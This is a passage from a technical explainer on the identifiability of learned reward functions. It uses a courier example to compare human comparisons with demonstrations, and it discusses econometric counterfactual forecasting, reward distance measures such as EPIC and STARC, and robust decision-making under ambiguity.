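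This is a worst case, and an observer can avoid it in this example by keeping the rewards to a moderate size. They also prove that a slight change in the demonstrator's policy can completely change the inferred reward function, but the proof uses reward functions close to zero, which describe people who hardly care what happens. It doesn't show that small errors are dangerous when people have stronger preferences. In experiments in 2021, Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and that more accurate models reduce these errors.

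### Comparisons

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about policies also applies to answers if we treat each question as a state and each answer as an action, and let the planner turn a reward function for trips into answers about them. A judge who names the better trip under $R$ then gives the same answers as one who names the worse trip under $-R$, and a judge with no preferences could give the same answers by following a fixed rule. The arguments about simplicity and about more environments also carry over, so asking more questions doesn't remove the ambiguity.

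The extra assumptions differ in how plausible they are. When we ask the courier which trip they prefer, we assume that they understand "prefer" and answer honestly, which settles the sign of the reward function. This is usually a safer assumption than that their daily routine is close to optimal. Poor planning also matters less, because we show the courier two complete trips and they don't have to find them. But a person who discounts hyperbolically may still rank two delayed outcomes differently depending on when we ask, and a judge who finds a trip more attractive because of how it looks on video will mislead an observer who treats the answer as a true preference.

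## Using comparisons and demonstrations together

A courier's answers and routes rest on different assumptions, so an observer may want both. The second kind of data helps only if it contains something that the first lacks. Skalse and colleagues prove that if neither of two sources is at least as informative as the other, having both leaves strictly less ambiguity than having either one alone. Adding a source never increases the ambiguity, because the combined data separate any two reward functions that either source separates. If source A is not at least as informative as source B, then B separates some pair that A doesn't. The combined data separate that pair too, so they leave less ambiguity than A alone. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that they also leave less ambiguity than B alone.

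If one source already contains all the information in the other, combining them reveals no more about the reward function than the more informative source does alone. Skalse and colleagues call it unfortunate that most kinds of data seem to have similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same.

### What comparisons already contain

If the observer has unlimited data from one town and knows how noisy the courier's answers and routes are, demonstrations from a soft-optimal courier add no information about the reward function beyond what noisy comparisons of all full trips provide. The comparisons cannot determine shaping with the same potential at every start state or the rewards of unreachable steps. The demonstrations cannot determine these either, nor can they determine shaping with potentials that differ between start states or how reward is distributed between next states.

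The observer could even calculate the demonstrations in advance, because every reward function that fits the comparisons implies the same soft-optimal behaviour. In the courier's town, the observer could also calculate the comparisons from the demonstrations, because, as we saw, both kinds of data leave the same two numbers free, the potentials at the start and at the shop. This stops working if the courier begins some mornings at the shop. Watching those mornings reveals nothing new, since the observer has already seen the courier choose between the two roads there. But comparing a trip from the shop with one from the usual start shows, as before, that the two potentials are equal. Demonstrations can't show this because the courier never chooses where the morning begins, so no behaviour depends on how the rewards after one start compare with those after the other.

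Similarly, demonstrations identify only the average reward of the bridge that is open half the time, but comparisons can separate the rewards of the two outcomes. If a crossing is worth 3 when the bridge is open and 0 when it is closed, the courier prefers the open crossing in 95% of comparisons (with $\beta = 1$). If both crossings were worth 1.5, the average would be the same, but the courier would prefer each one half the time.

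Without noise, comparisons show only the order of the trips, and the ranking changes:

| Comparisons of full trips | No chance and one start | Chance or several starts |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | As informative as soft-optimal demonstrations | More informative |
| Noiseless | Less informative | Neither contains the other |

The theorem applies to the last cell. We fix the certain road's reward at 1 to set the level. A soft-optimal courier takes the bridge 62 times in 100, which shows that the rewards for the open and closed bridge average 1.5, but not which is higher. Noiseless comparisons show that the open bridge is better than the certain road and the closed bridge is worse, but not by how much. Together, the two kinds of data show something neither could show alone. The two bridge rewards sum to 3 and lie on opposite sides of 1, so the open bridge is worth more than 2 and the closed bridge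 is worth 3 minus that amount. The theorem guarantees only that combining the data reduces the ambiguity, and here the exact rewards remain unknown.

### What demonstrations add in practice

A town with 20 successive forks has about a million routes, and an observer can ask about only a few of them. Suppose the observer asks the courier to compare only trips that a learning program has tried, and the program hasn't yet found the careful road. The courier prefers the direct trip to the careless one 75 times in 100, so the observer concludes that going directly home is best. Watching the courier for a few mornings would correct this, because the courier makes the careful trip on 61 mornings in 100.

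Demonstrations can also be more efficient than comparisons. As Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, an answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information. A demonstration can carry more because it selects one trajectory from all the possible ones. The advantage is modest in the courier's town, where a trip involves at most two choices. After 100 demonstrations, the standard errors of the two gaps between returns are 0.22 and 0.33. It takes 200 comparisons, 100 for each gap, to get similar standard errors of 0.21 and 0.29. Longer tasks involve more choices per demonstration, but people may find them hard to demonstrate.

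Even redundant data are useful as a check. If the comparisons imply that the courier will visit the shop on 69 mornings in 100, and the courier visits on only 46, some assumption is wrong. For example, the courier may wrongly believe that the careful road is often closed, which would affect the choice of route but not the judgement of a trip shown from start to finish. The mismatch doesn't show which assumption is wrong, but with only one kind of data the observer would not have noticed a problem.

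Finally, the demonstrations may come from another environment. Suppose the observer has comparisons from the courier with $\gamma = 0.9$, and has watched a second courier with the same rewards and $\gamma = 0.5$. The observer learns from the comparisons that the careful trip is worth 0.7 more than the direct one to the first courier, and from the second courier's routes that it is worth 0.5 less to the second. These values differ by 1.2, only because the careful road's reward is multiplied by 0.9 for the first courier and by 0.5 for the second. So 0.4 times that reward is 1.2, and the reward is 3.

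### The relative scale

In practice the observer rarely knows how noisy either source is, and a courier answering questions at a desk is unlikely to be exactly as consistent as the same courier in traffic. If the inverse temperature is $\beta_1$ for the answers and $\beta_2$ for the routes, the comparisons reveal $\beta_1 R$ and the demonstrations reveal $\beta_2 R$, each with its usual ambiguity. Suppose $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$. The courier then visits the shop on 65 mornings in 100 and takes the careful road on 73 visits in 100, and the observer calculates these gaps:

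| Source | Careful trip minus direct trip | Careful trip minus careless trip |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Demonstrations | 0.35 | 0.9 |

Both gaps are half as large in the demonstrations as in the comparisons, so $\beta_2/\beta_1 = 0.5$. The observer learns this ratio but not either $\beta$ by itself, so adding more sources of this kind would not determine the scale of the reward.

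Ignoring the ratio does the most harm when the two sources cover different choices. Suppose the observer asks only about the careful and direct trips, and watches the courier only at the shop. This gives gaps of 0.7 and 0.9. If the observer treats these as being in the same units, they will place the careless trip 0.2 below the direct one, but the true difference is 1.1. The observer can't detect the mistake from the data, because no gap appears in both sources.

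Econometricians met this problem when they joined observed choices with stated ones, meaning the choices people say they would make in hypothetical situations. Observed choices are real, but cost and travel time often rise together, and nobody can be observed using a service that doesn't exist yet. A survey can vary each feature separately. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed estimating both kinds together in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), which they applied to commuters' choices of transport. In the logit version of the method, an option with fixed utility $v_i$ has choice probabilities

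$$P_{\text{observed}}(i) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}, \qquad P_{\text{stated}}(i) = \frac{e^{\mu v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mu v_j}}.$$

The weights on features such as cost and time are the same for both sources, and the researcher estimates them along with the relative scale $\mu$. If $\mu$ is below 1, the stated choices are noisier. Each source may also have its own terms, such as one for a general tendency to favour trains in surveys.

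In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere added a test of whether the two sources' weights are proportional. *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (Hensher, Louviere and Swait, 1999) describes it in full. The researcher first fits a separate model to each source, then a joint model in which the weights on the $K$ shared features are proportional. The separate models have $2K$ of these weights, while the joint model has $K$ weights and one relative scale, so it has $K-1$ fewer numbers to adjust. If the weights are proportional, twice the drop in log-likelihood from the separate models to the joint one follows a chi-square distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. The courier's two gaps would allow a test with one degree of freedom, but a single shared gap would allow no test because some ratio would always fit.

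Hensher and colleagues count more than a dozen applications of the test with few serious rejections. This is encouraging, although small samples can pass simply because their estimates are imprecise. In one application from 1994, Morikawa compared Dutch travellers' actual choices between train and car with their ratings of hypothetical trips. The weights were proportional, with a relative scale of 0.27, so the noise was about 3.7 times as wide in the ratings as in the actual choices. *A Comparison of Elasticities Derived from Multinomial Logit, Nested Logit and Heteroscedastic* (Hensher and Louviere, 1998) reports the opposite for Australian commuters, whose actual choices were about twice as noisy as their stated ones. So an observer can't assume which source is more reliable.

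Sometimes the weights are not proportional. In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada fitted a joint model to 255 observed and 434 stated choices between train, bus and car. They estimated a relative scale of 1.33, not significantly different from 1, and the joint model reproduced the number of passengers on each route fairly well. They don't report the test of proportional weights, but it can be calculated from their log-likelihoods, which are −149.25 and −271.18 for the separate models and −427.59 for the joint one. The statistic is 14.3 with 3 degrees of freedom, well above the 5 per cent threshold of 7.8. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the same people answered several survey questions. The estimated value of an hour of a business traveller's time also differs greatly, at about 1,500 yen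 from the observed choices and 400 from the stated ones. The joint model's estimate of 560 yen is a compromise between two sets of choices that may not come from one utility function.

If the test rejects equal preferences, the relative scale has no clear meaning. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* modelled South Africa and Zimbabwe separately because the test rejected equal preferences between the two countries. Comparisons and demonstrations from the same person can also reflect different preferences. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and others which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. No value of $\mu$ reconciles those two preferences, so someone has to decide which one the car should follow.

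The noise can also change within a single source. In *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, Bradley and Daly (1992) treated rankings of bus services by about 300 Stockholm commuters as series of choices, first the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. By the eighth choice, the scale had fallen to between 0.19 and 0.24 of its value for the first. In a Dutch survey about trains, the scale at the thirteenth question was about a third of its value at the second, probably because people got tired. Correcting for such changes can also alter the relative weights. When Bradley and Daly assumed constant noise in one of the Stockholm experiments, avoiding a change of bus mattered about as much as a 20 per cent shorter trip. When they let the noise vary, it mattered 2.3 times as much. Researchers who collect long series of comparisons from the same annotators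 may face the same bias.

### Experiments with both kinds of data

Most machine learning experiments test whether a program performs better with both kinds of data, not whether the reward function becomes less ambiguous. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained programs to play nine video games without access to the score. Each program first imitated human demonstrations, then improved by maximising a reward function fitted to comparisons of 1.7-second clips, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. In most runs, a simulated judge with access to the score made the comparisons.

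Adding comparisons to demonstrations produced better play than imitation alone in nearly all the games. Adding demonstrations to comparisons helped greatly in four games, mainly ones that are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, programs trained on comparisons alone made no progress, since they never reached the parts of the game that a judge would need to see. In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations led to better play than 6,800 comparisons without them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They made performance worse in Enduro, a racing game in which the human demonstrator played relatively poorly.

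These gains come from coverage and efficiency, the advantages of demonstrations when data are limited. The reward function remained ambiguous. All clips had 25 steps, so the comparisons could not determine the reward's scale or a constant added to it at every step. Ibarz and colleagues regularly rescaled the fitted rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, which fixes both by convention. They chose 0.05 because it made training stable.

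Robots call for more economical methods, since people can't label thousands of clips for each one. Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced a method called DemPref, which Bıyık and colleagues developed further. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\omega$. If $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the feature totals of trajectory $\xi$, the demonstrations turn an initial belief $P(\omega)$ into

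$$b(\omega) \propto P(\omega)\,\exp\Bigl(\beta^D\,\omega\cdot\sum_{\xi}\Phi(\xi)\Bigr),$$

where the sum covers all demonstrations and $\beta^D$ expresses how far the robot trusts them. The robot then asks the person to choose between trajectories and updates the belief after each answer.

The formula leaves out a factor that would compare each demonstration with the trajectories the person could have chosen instead. A demonstration of the careful trip therefore favours weights that make this trip valuable, but it doesn't count against weights that make the direct trip even more valuable, except through the method's limit on the size of the weights. The comparisons have to supply the evidence against those weights. The researcher also sets $\beta^D$ by hand, so the relative scale here is an assumption rather than an estimate.

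Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields the most information. With unlimited data the order would make no difference, but with limited data the robot can use the demonstrations to choose better questions. It also has to choose questions that people can answer. If the right speed for a car to merge is somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour, asking someone to compare 24.9 with 25.1 would halve the range, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. In simulations and in two studies with people and a robot arm, the combined method learned reward functions more efficiently than the alternatives.

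Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, use both kinds of data throughout training instead of one after the other. Their method, LEOPARD, turns demonstrations into comparisons by assuming that each one is better than everything the program has done so far. If $D$ is the set of the program's own trajectories, a demonstration $\xi$ contributes the probability

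$$\frac{e^{\beta G(\xi)}}{e^{\beta G(\xi)} + \sum_{\tau \in D} e^{\beta G(\tau)}}.$$

Each type of feedback can have its own $\beta$, and the method can also use rankings of the demonstrations and examples of bad behaviour. The method avoids summing over all possible trajectories, but it replaces the soft-optimal model with an assumption that becomes false once the program plays as well as the demonstrator.

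LEOPARD was tested on four simulated tasks, with simulated feedback and 16 runs for each condition. The tasks were making simulated bodies run (Half Cheetah and Ant), avoiding a cliff on a grid (Cliff Walking), and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). With equal shares of comparisons and demonstrations, LEOPARD scored higher than both rival methods on every task. In Half Cheetah it reached 5,650, against 1,540 for the best version of the common approach, which learns from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. In Ant it reached 2,630, against 150 for the best version of a method that trains on both at once. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that this second method's two training objectives may conflict. LEOPARD also used rankings of the demonstrations, which its rivals couldn't use, so its lead can't be attributed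 solely to how it combines the two kinds of data.

Comparing conditions within LEOPARD is more useful here because they use the same method and roughly the same total amount of feedback. The mixed condition uses half as many comparisons as the comparisons-only condition and half as many demonstrations as the demonstrations-only condition. The table gives the average final score and its standard error.

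| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Demonstrations only | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Half of each | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |

The mixture of comparisons and demonstrations came first in two tasks and second in the other two. Its leads over demonstrations alone are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, and the Cliff Walking figures leave out two mixture runs and three demonstration-only runs that scored extremely low. The clearest difference was in Cliff Walking, where comparisons alone did badly but half as many comparisons with some demonstrations did well. A mixture looks like a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know in advance which kind of data will suit a task, though the experiment gives little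 reason to expect it to beat the better of the two.

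## Predicting behaviour when the environment changes

Ambiguity in a reward function matters only if the candidates that fit the data lead to different answers for the intended use. That often depends on whether the courier's town stays the same.

### Uses in the same environment

The table shows which questions about the original town an observer can answer with unlimited data, assuming the observer knows $\beta$ wherever answers or routes are noisy.

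| Data | Which policy is best? | How much better is one policy than another? | What is a single step worth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of all fragments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trips | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soft-optimal demonstrations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Optimal demonstrations | Yes | No | No |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trips | Only if nothing happens by chance | No | No |

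Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of most types of data is harmless if the only goal is an optimal policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception when chance is involved, as the bridge example showed.

In practice a learning program may not find the optimal policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to infer rewards that rank all policies correctly. Suppose an observer of an optimal courier infers rewards of 2.69 for going directly home, 0 for the step to the shop, 3 for the careful road and 2.99 for the careless one. These rewards fit the courier's behaviour because the careful trip is still best. But if a program settles on the careless trip, it will appear to have lost only 0.009 when it has really lost 1.8, and going directly home will appear no better.

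### Changes to the courier's town

The last column of the table matters little while the town stays the same, but it can determine what we predict once the town changes. The next table gives the return of the best trip that starts on the shop road, under the courier's original rewards (2 for the direct road, 0 for the step to the shop, 3 and 1 at the shop) and under the shaped ones (2, 2.7, 0 and −2). We attach each reward to a state and an action, so a road keeps its reward wherever it leads. Going directly home returns 2 in every case.

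| Change | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Same forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fee of 0.5 for the step to the shop | 2.2 | 2.2 | Yes |
| The careful road closes | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| The careful road pays 1.5 less | 1.35 | 1.35 | Yes |
| The careful road pays half as much | 1.35 | 2.7 | No |
| The discount rate falls to 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | No |
| The shop closes and its road leads straight home | 0 | 2.7 | No |

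In the last row, the true courier would go directly home, because the shop road now earns no reward. Under the shaped rewards, the shop road is better because the 2.7 for that step was offsetting lower rewards at the shop, and a courier who no longer passes the shop gets the 2.7 without the later deduction. A soft-optimal courier with $\beta = 1$ would take the shop road on 12 mornings in 100 under the original rewards and on 67 in 100 under the shaped ones. The observer's evidence from the old town does not support one figure over the other.

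The observer can account for the pay cut of 1.5 by subtracting it from whatever reward they have inferred. To account for the halving of pay, they have to know the level of pay, because halving 3 removes 1.5 while halving 0 removes nothing.

### When the forecast doesn't depend on the normalisation

Economists call a prediction of behaviour in a changed environment a counterfactual. Victor Aguirregabiria showed in 2010 that choice data suffice to predict the effect of adding known amounts to payoffs when agents have two options and a deadline. Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki extended this result to agents without a deadline, as did Norets and Tang (2014) independently in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*. Both pairs also showed that choice data generally do not suffice when the transition probabilities change. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete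 choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) then found a condition for when choice data suffice that covers nearly every change economists study. Kang proves that the economists' model is the same as the soft-optimal one, so the condition also applies to the courier.

We can derive the main case from earlier results. Let $r_a$ list the rewards of action $a$ in every state, and let $P_a$ be its transition matrix. If two reward functions both fit soft-optimal demonstrations, they differ by $(I-\gamma P_a)w$ for some function $w$ of states. Now suppose that the new rewards are

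$$\tilde r_a = H_a r_a + g_a,$$

where the observer knows the matrix $H_a$ and the amounts $g_a$, and that the new transition matrices and discount rate are $\tilde P_a$ and $\tilde\gamma$. The amounts $g_a$ cancel when we subtract one candidate from the other. The two candidates predict the same behaviour in the new environment exactly when their difference there has the harmless form again:

$$H_a(I-\gamma P_a)\,w = (I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_a)\,\tilde w \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

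The observer doesn't know $w$, so a suitable $\tilde w$ has to exist for every $w$. Solving for $\tilde w$ with one reference action $J$ and substituting the result for the other actions gives the condition

$$H_a(I-\gamma P_a)(I-\gamma P_J)^{-1} = (I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_a)(I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_J)^{-1}H_J.$$

A researcher can check whether a forecast will depend on the normalisation without knowing the rewards. The check requires only the transition probabilities and the planned change.

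With a fee, every $H_a$ is the identity matrix and the transitions stay the same, so both sides of the condition are equal. Removing an option also satisfies the condition if the other transitions don't change. If only the transitions change, the condition requires $(I-\gamma P_a)(I-\gamma P_J)^{-1}$ to stay the same for every action, which rarely happens. When the courier's shop road leads home instead, the equations for the two roads at the start can both hold only if $w(\text{shop}) = 0$, so the observer would already have to know the level of the rewards at the shop.

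When $H_a$ is the identity, the equation with $w$ and $\tilde w$ is the one Cao and colleagues used for demonstrations in two environments. They wanted it to have only constant solutions, because then watching the agent in the second environment identifies the reward. Forecasting instead requires a solution for every $w$. If the observer can fully predict behaviour in a new environment, watching the agent there reveals nothing new about the reward. The environments that would reveal most are therefore among those where the observer cannot fully predict behaviour.

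Kalouptsidi and colleagues also prove that very few changes to payoffs allow behaviour to be predicted whatever the transition probabilities are. One can add known amounts to the payoffs, multiply them all by the same number, or add the same amount to all of them. Changing payoffs by different percentages for different actions in the same state never allows such a prediction.

Predicting how much a change helps or harms the agent can require more information than predicting its behaviour. If all the courier's rewards double, every candidate reward function implies the same new behaviour. But the best trip returns 2.7 under the original rewards and 1.7 under rewards shaped by a potential that equals 1 at the start, so the courier could gain either 2.7 or 1.7 from the doubling. If the change instead adds known amounts to the payoffs, the data determine both the new behaviour and the gain.

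### Entry subsidies and farmland

The errors can be large. In a simulation by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, a firm decides each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, leaving brings in a scrap value of 10, and staying active has a fixed cost of 5.5 per period. Researchers rarely have data on these amounts, so they usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to 0. The table shows the predicted probability that an inactive firm enters when demand is low, under a subsidy of 0.9 and under a subsidy of 10 per cent of the entry cost. The two subsidies are equal when the entry cost is at its true value of 9. Without a subsidy, the probability is 73.0 per cent.

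| Assumption | Implied entry cost | Subsidy of 0.9 | Subsidy of 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 9 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Scrap value is 0 | −0.5 | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost is 0 | 113.5 | 80.3% | 99.8% |

All three models fit the firm's behaviour perfectly. If the researcher sets the scrap value to zero, entering looks less attractive, so the estimated entry cost must be negative to explain why firms enter. Reducing a negative cost by ten per cent makes entry less attractive, as a tax would, so the forecast has the wrong sign.

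The same happened with real data on whether American landowners plant crops. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated two models, one with the usual assumption that leaving land out of crops has no switching cost. In the other, they replaced that assumption with farmland resale prices, which they took as a measure of the value of owning a field. A statistical test rejected the usual assumption.

Both models predict exactly the same long-run response to higher crop returns: cropland rises by about 0.57 per cent for each 1 per cent increase. The change in returns adds a known amount to payoffs, because the data determine how payoffs depend on crop returns. The predictions differ for a policy resembling a fertiliser tax, which raises the cost of replanting by a tenth of the benefit of leaving a field fallow for a year. The usual model predicts 32 per cent more cropland, while the other predicts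 16 per cent less.

The models disagree because they estimate the benefit of leaving land fallow differently. In the usual model, planting costs \$722 an acre right after a crop and \$2,584 after a year without one, so leaving land fallow appears harmful and the tax becomes a subsidy. When resale prices are used, the costs are \$1,229 and \$1,119. The second pair is more plausible, but it assumes that land prices match owners' valuations, and the confidence intervals around its two costs are wide and overlap. These results are stronger evidence that the normalisation affects the prediction than that cropland would fall by 16 per cent.

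Changed transitions are less of a problem when researchers know more about payoffs. In the firm example, researchers can use prices and quantities to calculate the profit at each level of demand. If demand becomes more volatile, they can calculate the effect on expected profits directly, and all the normalisations give the same forecast. Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that most published forecasts about changed transitions are of this type, and are sound if the assumed form of the payoffs is right. They mention one exception, in which Aguirregabiria and Suzuki changed the part of the state that the firm itself controls and obtained predictions in the wrong direction.

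When several agents respond to each other, predictions can fail even if the only change is a known addition to the reward. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that a subsidy to one firm changes that firm's behaviour, which affects its rival much like a change in transition probabilities. The rival's response then depends on payoff levels that can't be identified from the data.

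*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't call a forecast identified if it is unique only after an arbitrary normalisation. This seems right, since otherwise both farmland models would count as having identified the effect of the tax.

### Confidence intervals for what the data determine

If every reward function that fits gives the same forecast, the only remaining uncertainty comes from limited data. Suppose an observer has watched the soft-optimal courier for 100 mornings and wants to predict what will happen when the careful road closes. As we saw, the log-odds of setting out for the shop will then be −1.1, or 25 mornings in 100. The observer can calculate this from the logarithms of the courier's choice probabilities. The standard error of the log-odds is about 0.37, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 14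 to 41 mornings in 100. Most of the uncertainty comes from the careless road, which the observer has seen the courier take only about eight times.

In a town with two forks, the observer can estimate the policy by counting. With thousands of states, the observer needs a flexible machine-learning model, which smooths over gaps in the data. The smoothing biases the estimated probabilities and any forecast computed from them, so the usual confidence intervals can be wrong. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* derives corrections that remove the leading part of the bias from errors in the estimated policy and transition probabilities. If the underlying estimates converge fast enough, the error of the corrected forecast shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and its variance is asymptotically as low as the model allows.

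The method can estimate the value of a policy the agent never followed and the value the agent would obtain with fewer options, such as after a road closes. It can also give a confidence interval for a quantity that depends on a normalisation, but that interval accounts only for sampling error. The two farmland models could each give a narrow interval for the effect of the tax, and the intervals might not overlap.

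The theory assumes that the agent takes every action with at least some minimum probability. This is restrictive for careful demonstrators, who may take some actions with probability near 0, where small errors in the probability cause large errors in its logarithm.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

So far each road has had the same reward wherever it led. If rewards may also depend on the next state, demonstrations determine only the average reward of each action, and forecasts can go wrong in a more drastic way. Skalse and colleagues prove the following. Take any true reward function, any old and new transition probabilities $P$ and $\tilde P$, and any list of numbers $L(s,a)$. Some reward function $R'$ has the same average rewards as the true one in the old environment, and therefore fits the same demonstrations, but satisfies

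$$\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,R'(s,a,s') = L(s,a)$$

for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. Where the environment has changed, the old demonstrations say nothing at all about what an action is now worth.

The bridge shows why. It was open half the time, and the courier's behaviour revealed that the open and closed rewards, $x$ and $y$, sum to 3. Suppose that the bridge is now open nine times in ten. To make a crossing worth 10 on average, we solve

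$$x + y = 3, \qquad 0.9x + 0.1y = 10,$$

and get 12.125 and −9.125. To make it worth −10, we take −12.875 and 15.875. Two different sets of odds always give two independent equations, so a solution exists for any target.

The theorem holds however small the change is, but small changes require extreme rewards. If the bridge were open 51 per cent of the time instead of 50, the rewards would have to be 426.5 and −423.5 for a crossing to be worth 10. An observer who knows that both rewards lie between 0 and 3 can conclude that the crossing is worth between 1.47 and 1.53. The theorem applies to unrestricted reward functions, and limiting the size of the rewards makes it much less of a problem when the change is small.

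The theorem also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If they depend only on the state and the action, this freedom disappears and the observer faces only the shaping problem from the courier's closed shop. The theorem does not apply to noisy comparisons of full trips, which can distinguish an open crossing from a closed one. Those comparisons leave only potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable steps undetermined, and shaping that takes the next state into account does not change which policy is best under any transition probabilities. An observer with such comparisons can therefore find the best policy in any new town with the same discount rate, provided that every step there was already reachable in the old one. A shop road that leads straight home does not meet this condition, because it is a new step that the comparisons did not cover.

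### Distances between reward functions

Someone who has learned a reward function in a simulation may want to know how far it is from the true one. Subtracting one from the other step by step would be misleading. For example, the courier's original and shaped rewards look very different but rank every policy the same way in the original town. The measures EPIC (Adam Gleave and others, 2020) and STARC (Joar Skalse and others, 2023) avoid this problem by converting each reward function to a standard form before comparing them.

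One version of STARC chooses a fixed policy $\pi$ and replaces each reward with

$$C(s,a) = \sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_\pi(s')\bigr] - V_\pi(s).$$

Shaping and redistribution between next states both leave $C$ unchanged. Dividing each reward function's list of $C$ values by its Euclidean norm removes the scale. The Euclidean distance between the two normalised lists then lies between 0 and 2.

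If $\pi$ tosses a fair coin at each fork, the courier's original rewards become 0.1 for the direct road, −0.1 for the step to the shop, and 1 and −1 at the shop. The shaped rewards become the same numbers, so the distance is 0. If the direct road were worth 0.5 instead of 2, the best trip would be the same, but the distance from the original would be 0.66. This distance reflects a difference in rewards that matters when the careful road closes.

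The distance depends on the transition probabilities, so a distance of 0 applies only to the town used to calculate it. In the town where the shop road leads home, the distance between the original and shaped rewards is 1.06. Someone who plans to use a learned reward elsewhere should therefore recalculate the distance with the new transition probabilities.

EPIC doesn't use transition probabilities. Its standard form averages rewards over randomly drawn states and actions, including steps that the environment would never produce. This makes it suitable for comparing rewards across environments, but the result depends partly on rewards for impossible steps, which the data may not determine. Both measures also require the true reward function or a trusted substitute, so they are more useful for testing a method than for deciding what to do when the true reward is unknown.

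### Bounds and robust choices

An observer who can't identify a forecast can still report its range. In the town where the shop road leads home, the log-odds of taking it are $0.9m - 2$, where $m$ is the undetermined potential at the shop. Without further assumptions, the log-odds could be any number. Now make the mild assumption that all rewards lie between 0 and 3. The rewards at the shop are $3-m$ and $1-m$, so $m$ must lie between 0 and 1, and the log-odds between −2 and −1.1. The courier will therefore take the shop road on 12 to 25 mornings in 100, and the direct road is the better one, even though the reward is still not identified.

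*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for large models. The researcher states only assumptions they find credible, such as positive entry costs, and a program searches for the smallest and largest forecasts among all payoffs that fit those assumptions and the data. When the forecast is a single number, such as average welfare, every value between these two extremes is also possible under mild conditions. The method also gives confidence sets that account for sampling error.

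Das, Roberts and Tybout compared export subsidies in 2007 and found that subsidies to export revenue bring the highest net returns and subsidies to entry costs the lowest. A later reanalysis found that this ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original ones, but only if the scrap value is the same in every state. If it varies, entry subsidies could bring higher net returns than revenue subsidies. Policymakers can therefore see that the choice depends on whether scrap value varies across states, which a single forecast would not have shown.

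Sometimes the observer has to act on the reward, and a range is not enough. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that the test of Skalse and colleagues only shows whether the candidates agree, and not how much a disagreement would cost. They describe a use by a set of possible choices $x$ and a loss $\mathcal L(r,x)$, the cost of choosing $x$ if the true reward is $r$. They recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over the set $\mathcal R$ of rewards that fit:

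$$\min_x\,\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\,\mathcal L(r,x).$$

The larger this expression is, the less informative the data are for that use. If it is too large, one needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

Suppose we have to plan the courier's route in the changed town, and know only that rewards lie between −3 and 3. Then $m$ can be anything from 0 to 4, and the shop road may be worse than the direct one by up to 2 or better by up to 1.6. Always taking the direct road has a worst-case expected loss of 1.6. Taking it with probability 0.56 and the shop road otherwise lowers this to 0.89. If rewards lie between 0 and 3 instead, the direct road has no worst-case loss. The recommended choice depends heavily on the limits of the set, where the evidence is usually weakest. An observer with some idea of which rewards are likely might do better by weighting them accordingly.

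No single algorithm solves this problem for every use. Lazzati and Metelli provide one, Rob-ReL, that estimates how much better one given policy is than another. It accepts noiseless comparisons of trajectories and policies, as well as demonstrations from agents that fall short of optimal performance by no more than a known amount. It finds the smallest and largest differences between the two policies' performance under any reward that fits this data, then reports the midpoint as its estimate and half the gap between them as the largest possible error. Lazzati and Metelli prove that with enough data the true error exceeds this bound by at most a chosen $\varepsilon$, and that the data and computing time needed grow polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof requires some reward function to satisfy all the constraints with some margin.

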